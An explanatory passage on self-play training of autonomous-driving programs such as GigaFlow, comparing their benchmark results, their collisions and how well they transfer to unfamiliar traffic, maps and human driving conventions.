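Driving is the most demanding test of this kind so far, because people outside the project designed the benchmarks, which include real road layouts. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program called GigaFlow entirely in simulation, without examples of human driving. It drove 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days.

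A single neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in GigaFlow's world, up to 150 at a time. In ordinary self-play, this would produce very uniform traffic, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each road user its own random mixture of rewards. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each driver's decisions take account of its own mixture but not the others', so it has to cope with neighbors whose behavior it cannot predict.

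The GigaFlow driving program trained on eight artificial maps, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored. Mirroring a map turns traffic that keeps right into traffic that keeps left, so the program trained on both. Moving from American to British roads would therefore be less of a sudden shift for it than for a program trained only to keep right.

Without further training, GigaFlow outperformed the best earlier specialist programs on each of three driving tests. Two of these tests, nuPlan and Waymax, use real roads and situations from recorded drives. In nuPlan, GigaFlow had 15 collisions in 1,118 situations, and in Waymax it had 187 in 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that GigaFlow could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. Many of the others happened because a situation began with two road users already overlapping, or because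 another car swerved into GigaFlow's.

GigaFlow faced a smaller change in the third test, CARLA, because its training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method, but their programs had a harder task because they were trained only on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the team hopes to use them. The table compares GigaFlow with the one of their two programs that completed more of the CARLA routes and had fewer collisions in Waymax. Scores in the three CARLA tests combine the share of the route completed with penalties for violations. The other program scored higher on two of the three, with 30 on the Leaderboard and 27 on the LAV routes.

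| Test | GigaFlow | Program trained on Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 96.4 |

Tartu's single map does not explain the whole gap. The map had 436 kilometers of lanes, compared with 136 for GigaFlow's eight maps before alteration. The Tartu program also had about a tenth as many adjustable weights as GigaFlow's and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500. Many of its penalties came from rules that differed between training and test. Stop signs are rare in Tartu, so the researchers had trained it to treat them as yield signs. Of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, about 84% occurred because CARLA penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

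Other failures suggest limits to transfer. The program sometimes stopped midway through tight turns that were unlike those in Tartu. It also used the oncoming lane to pass vehicles waiting at a red light, which training had not penalized. But it hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow did, so its ability to avoid collisions carried over much better than its ability to follow traffic rules.

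### Where the drivers' transfer stops

GigaFlow averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometers, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this through self-play in their own simulator, where the same program controlled every driver and all were set to prioritize safety. Because the other drivers were familiar and unusually careful, the result cannot show how safely GigaFlow would drive among people.

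*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested self-play drivers, trained without GigaFlow's random mixture of rewards, in several kinds of traffic. The table shows scores out of 100 in 1,000 difficult situations. A driver scores zero in a situation if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. IDM is a widely used set of rules for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. PDM is a more elaborate rule-based driver that compares several possible speeds before acting.

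| Driver | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | −22% |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | −17% |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | −27% |

The self-play driver scored 22% lower in IDM traffic, which it had not trained with, than in self-play traffic. The two rule-based drivers, which had not trained with any traffic, lost about as much. Even the IDM driver did worse in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic. Much of the self-play driver's drop must therefore come from IDM traffic being harder to deal with, rather than from training only in self-play traffic. The self-play driver also did far better than the other two in both kinds of traffic.

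Collisions are better evidence of overfitting (learning habits that work only in the training conditions). Self-play drivers caused almost no collisions in self-play traffic but about ten times as many in IDM traffic. This gap did not steadily shrink over 100 billion training steps. If the drivers had been learning to avoid collisions in general, more training should have helped in both kinds of traffic.

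GigaFlow did well with IDM traffic, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to its varied driving styles. GigaFlow also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. But the consistent lack of progress in their own experiment suggests that more driving with uniform partners would not have been enough.

Self-play may not be necessary if the traffic is varied in other ways. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a program that controlled one car in mixed traffic with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten surrounding cars. Self-play brought no consistent advantage, even though those versions trained for twice as many updates. Adding further perturbations or data augmentation to self-play slightly lowered the average score over six tests, from 93.1 to between 92.2 and 92.4.

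Human drivers are harder to prepare for because many of their habits are conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between two cars driven by copies of the same program, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the yield lines from the program changed its behavior in only one encounter. The cars followed a convention that worked between copies, but human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait.

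More random variety would not necessarily correct this, since nothing in the simulation makes the human convention better than its opposite. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore add a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play, which keeps the program's behavior closer to what people expect. Practice on a new map can help with unfamiliar roads. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents a method that adapts a driving program to another city through self-play in a simulator built from that city's map.
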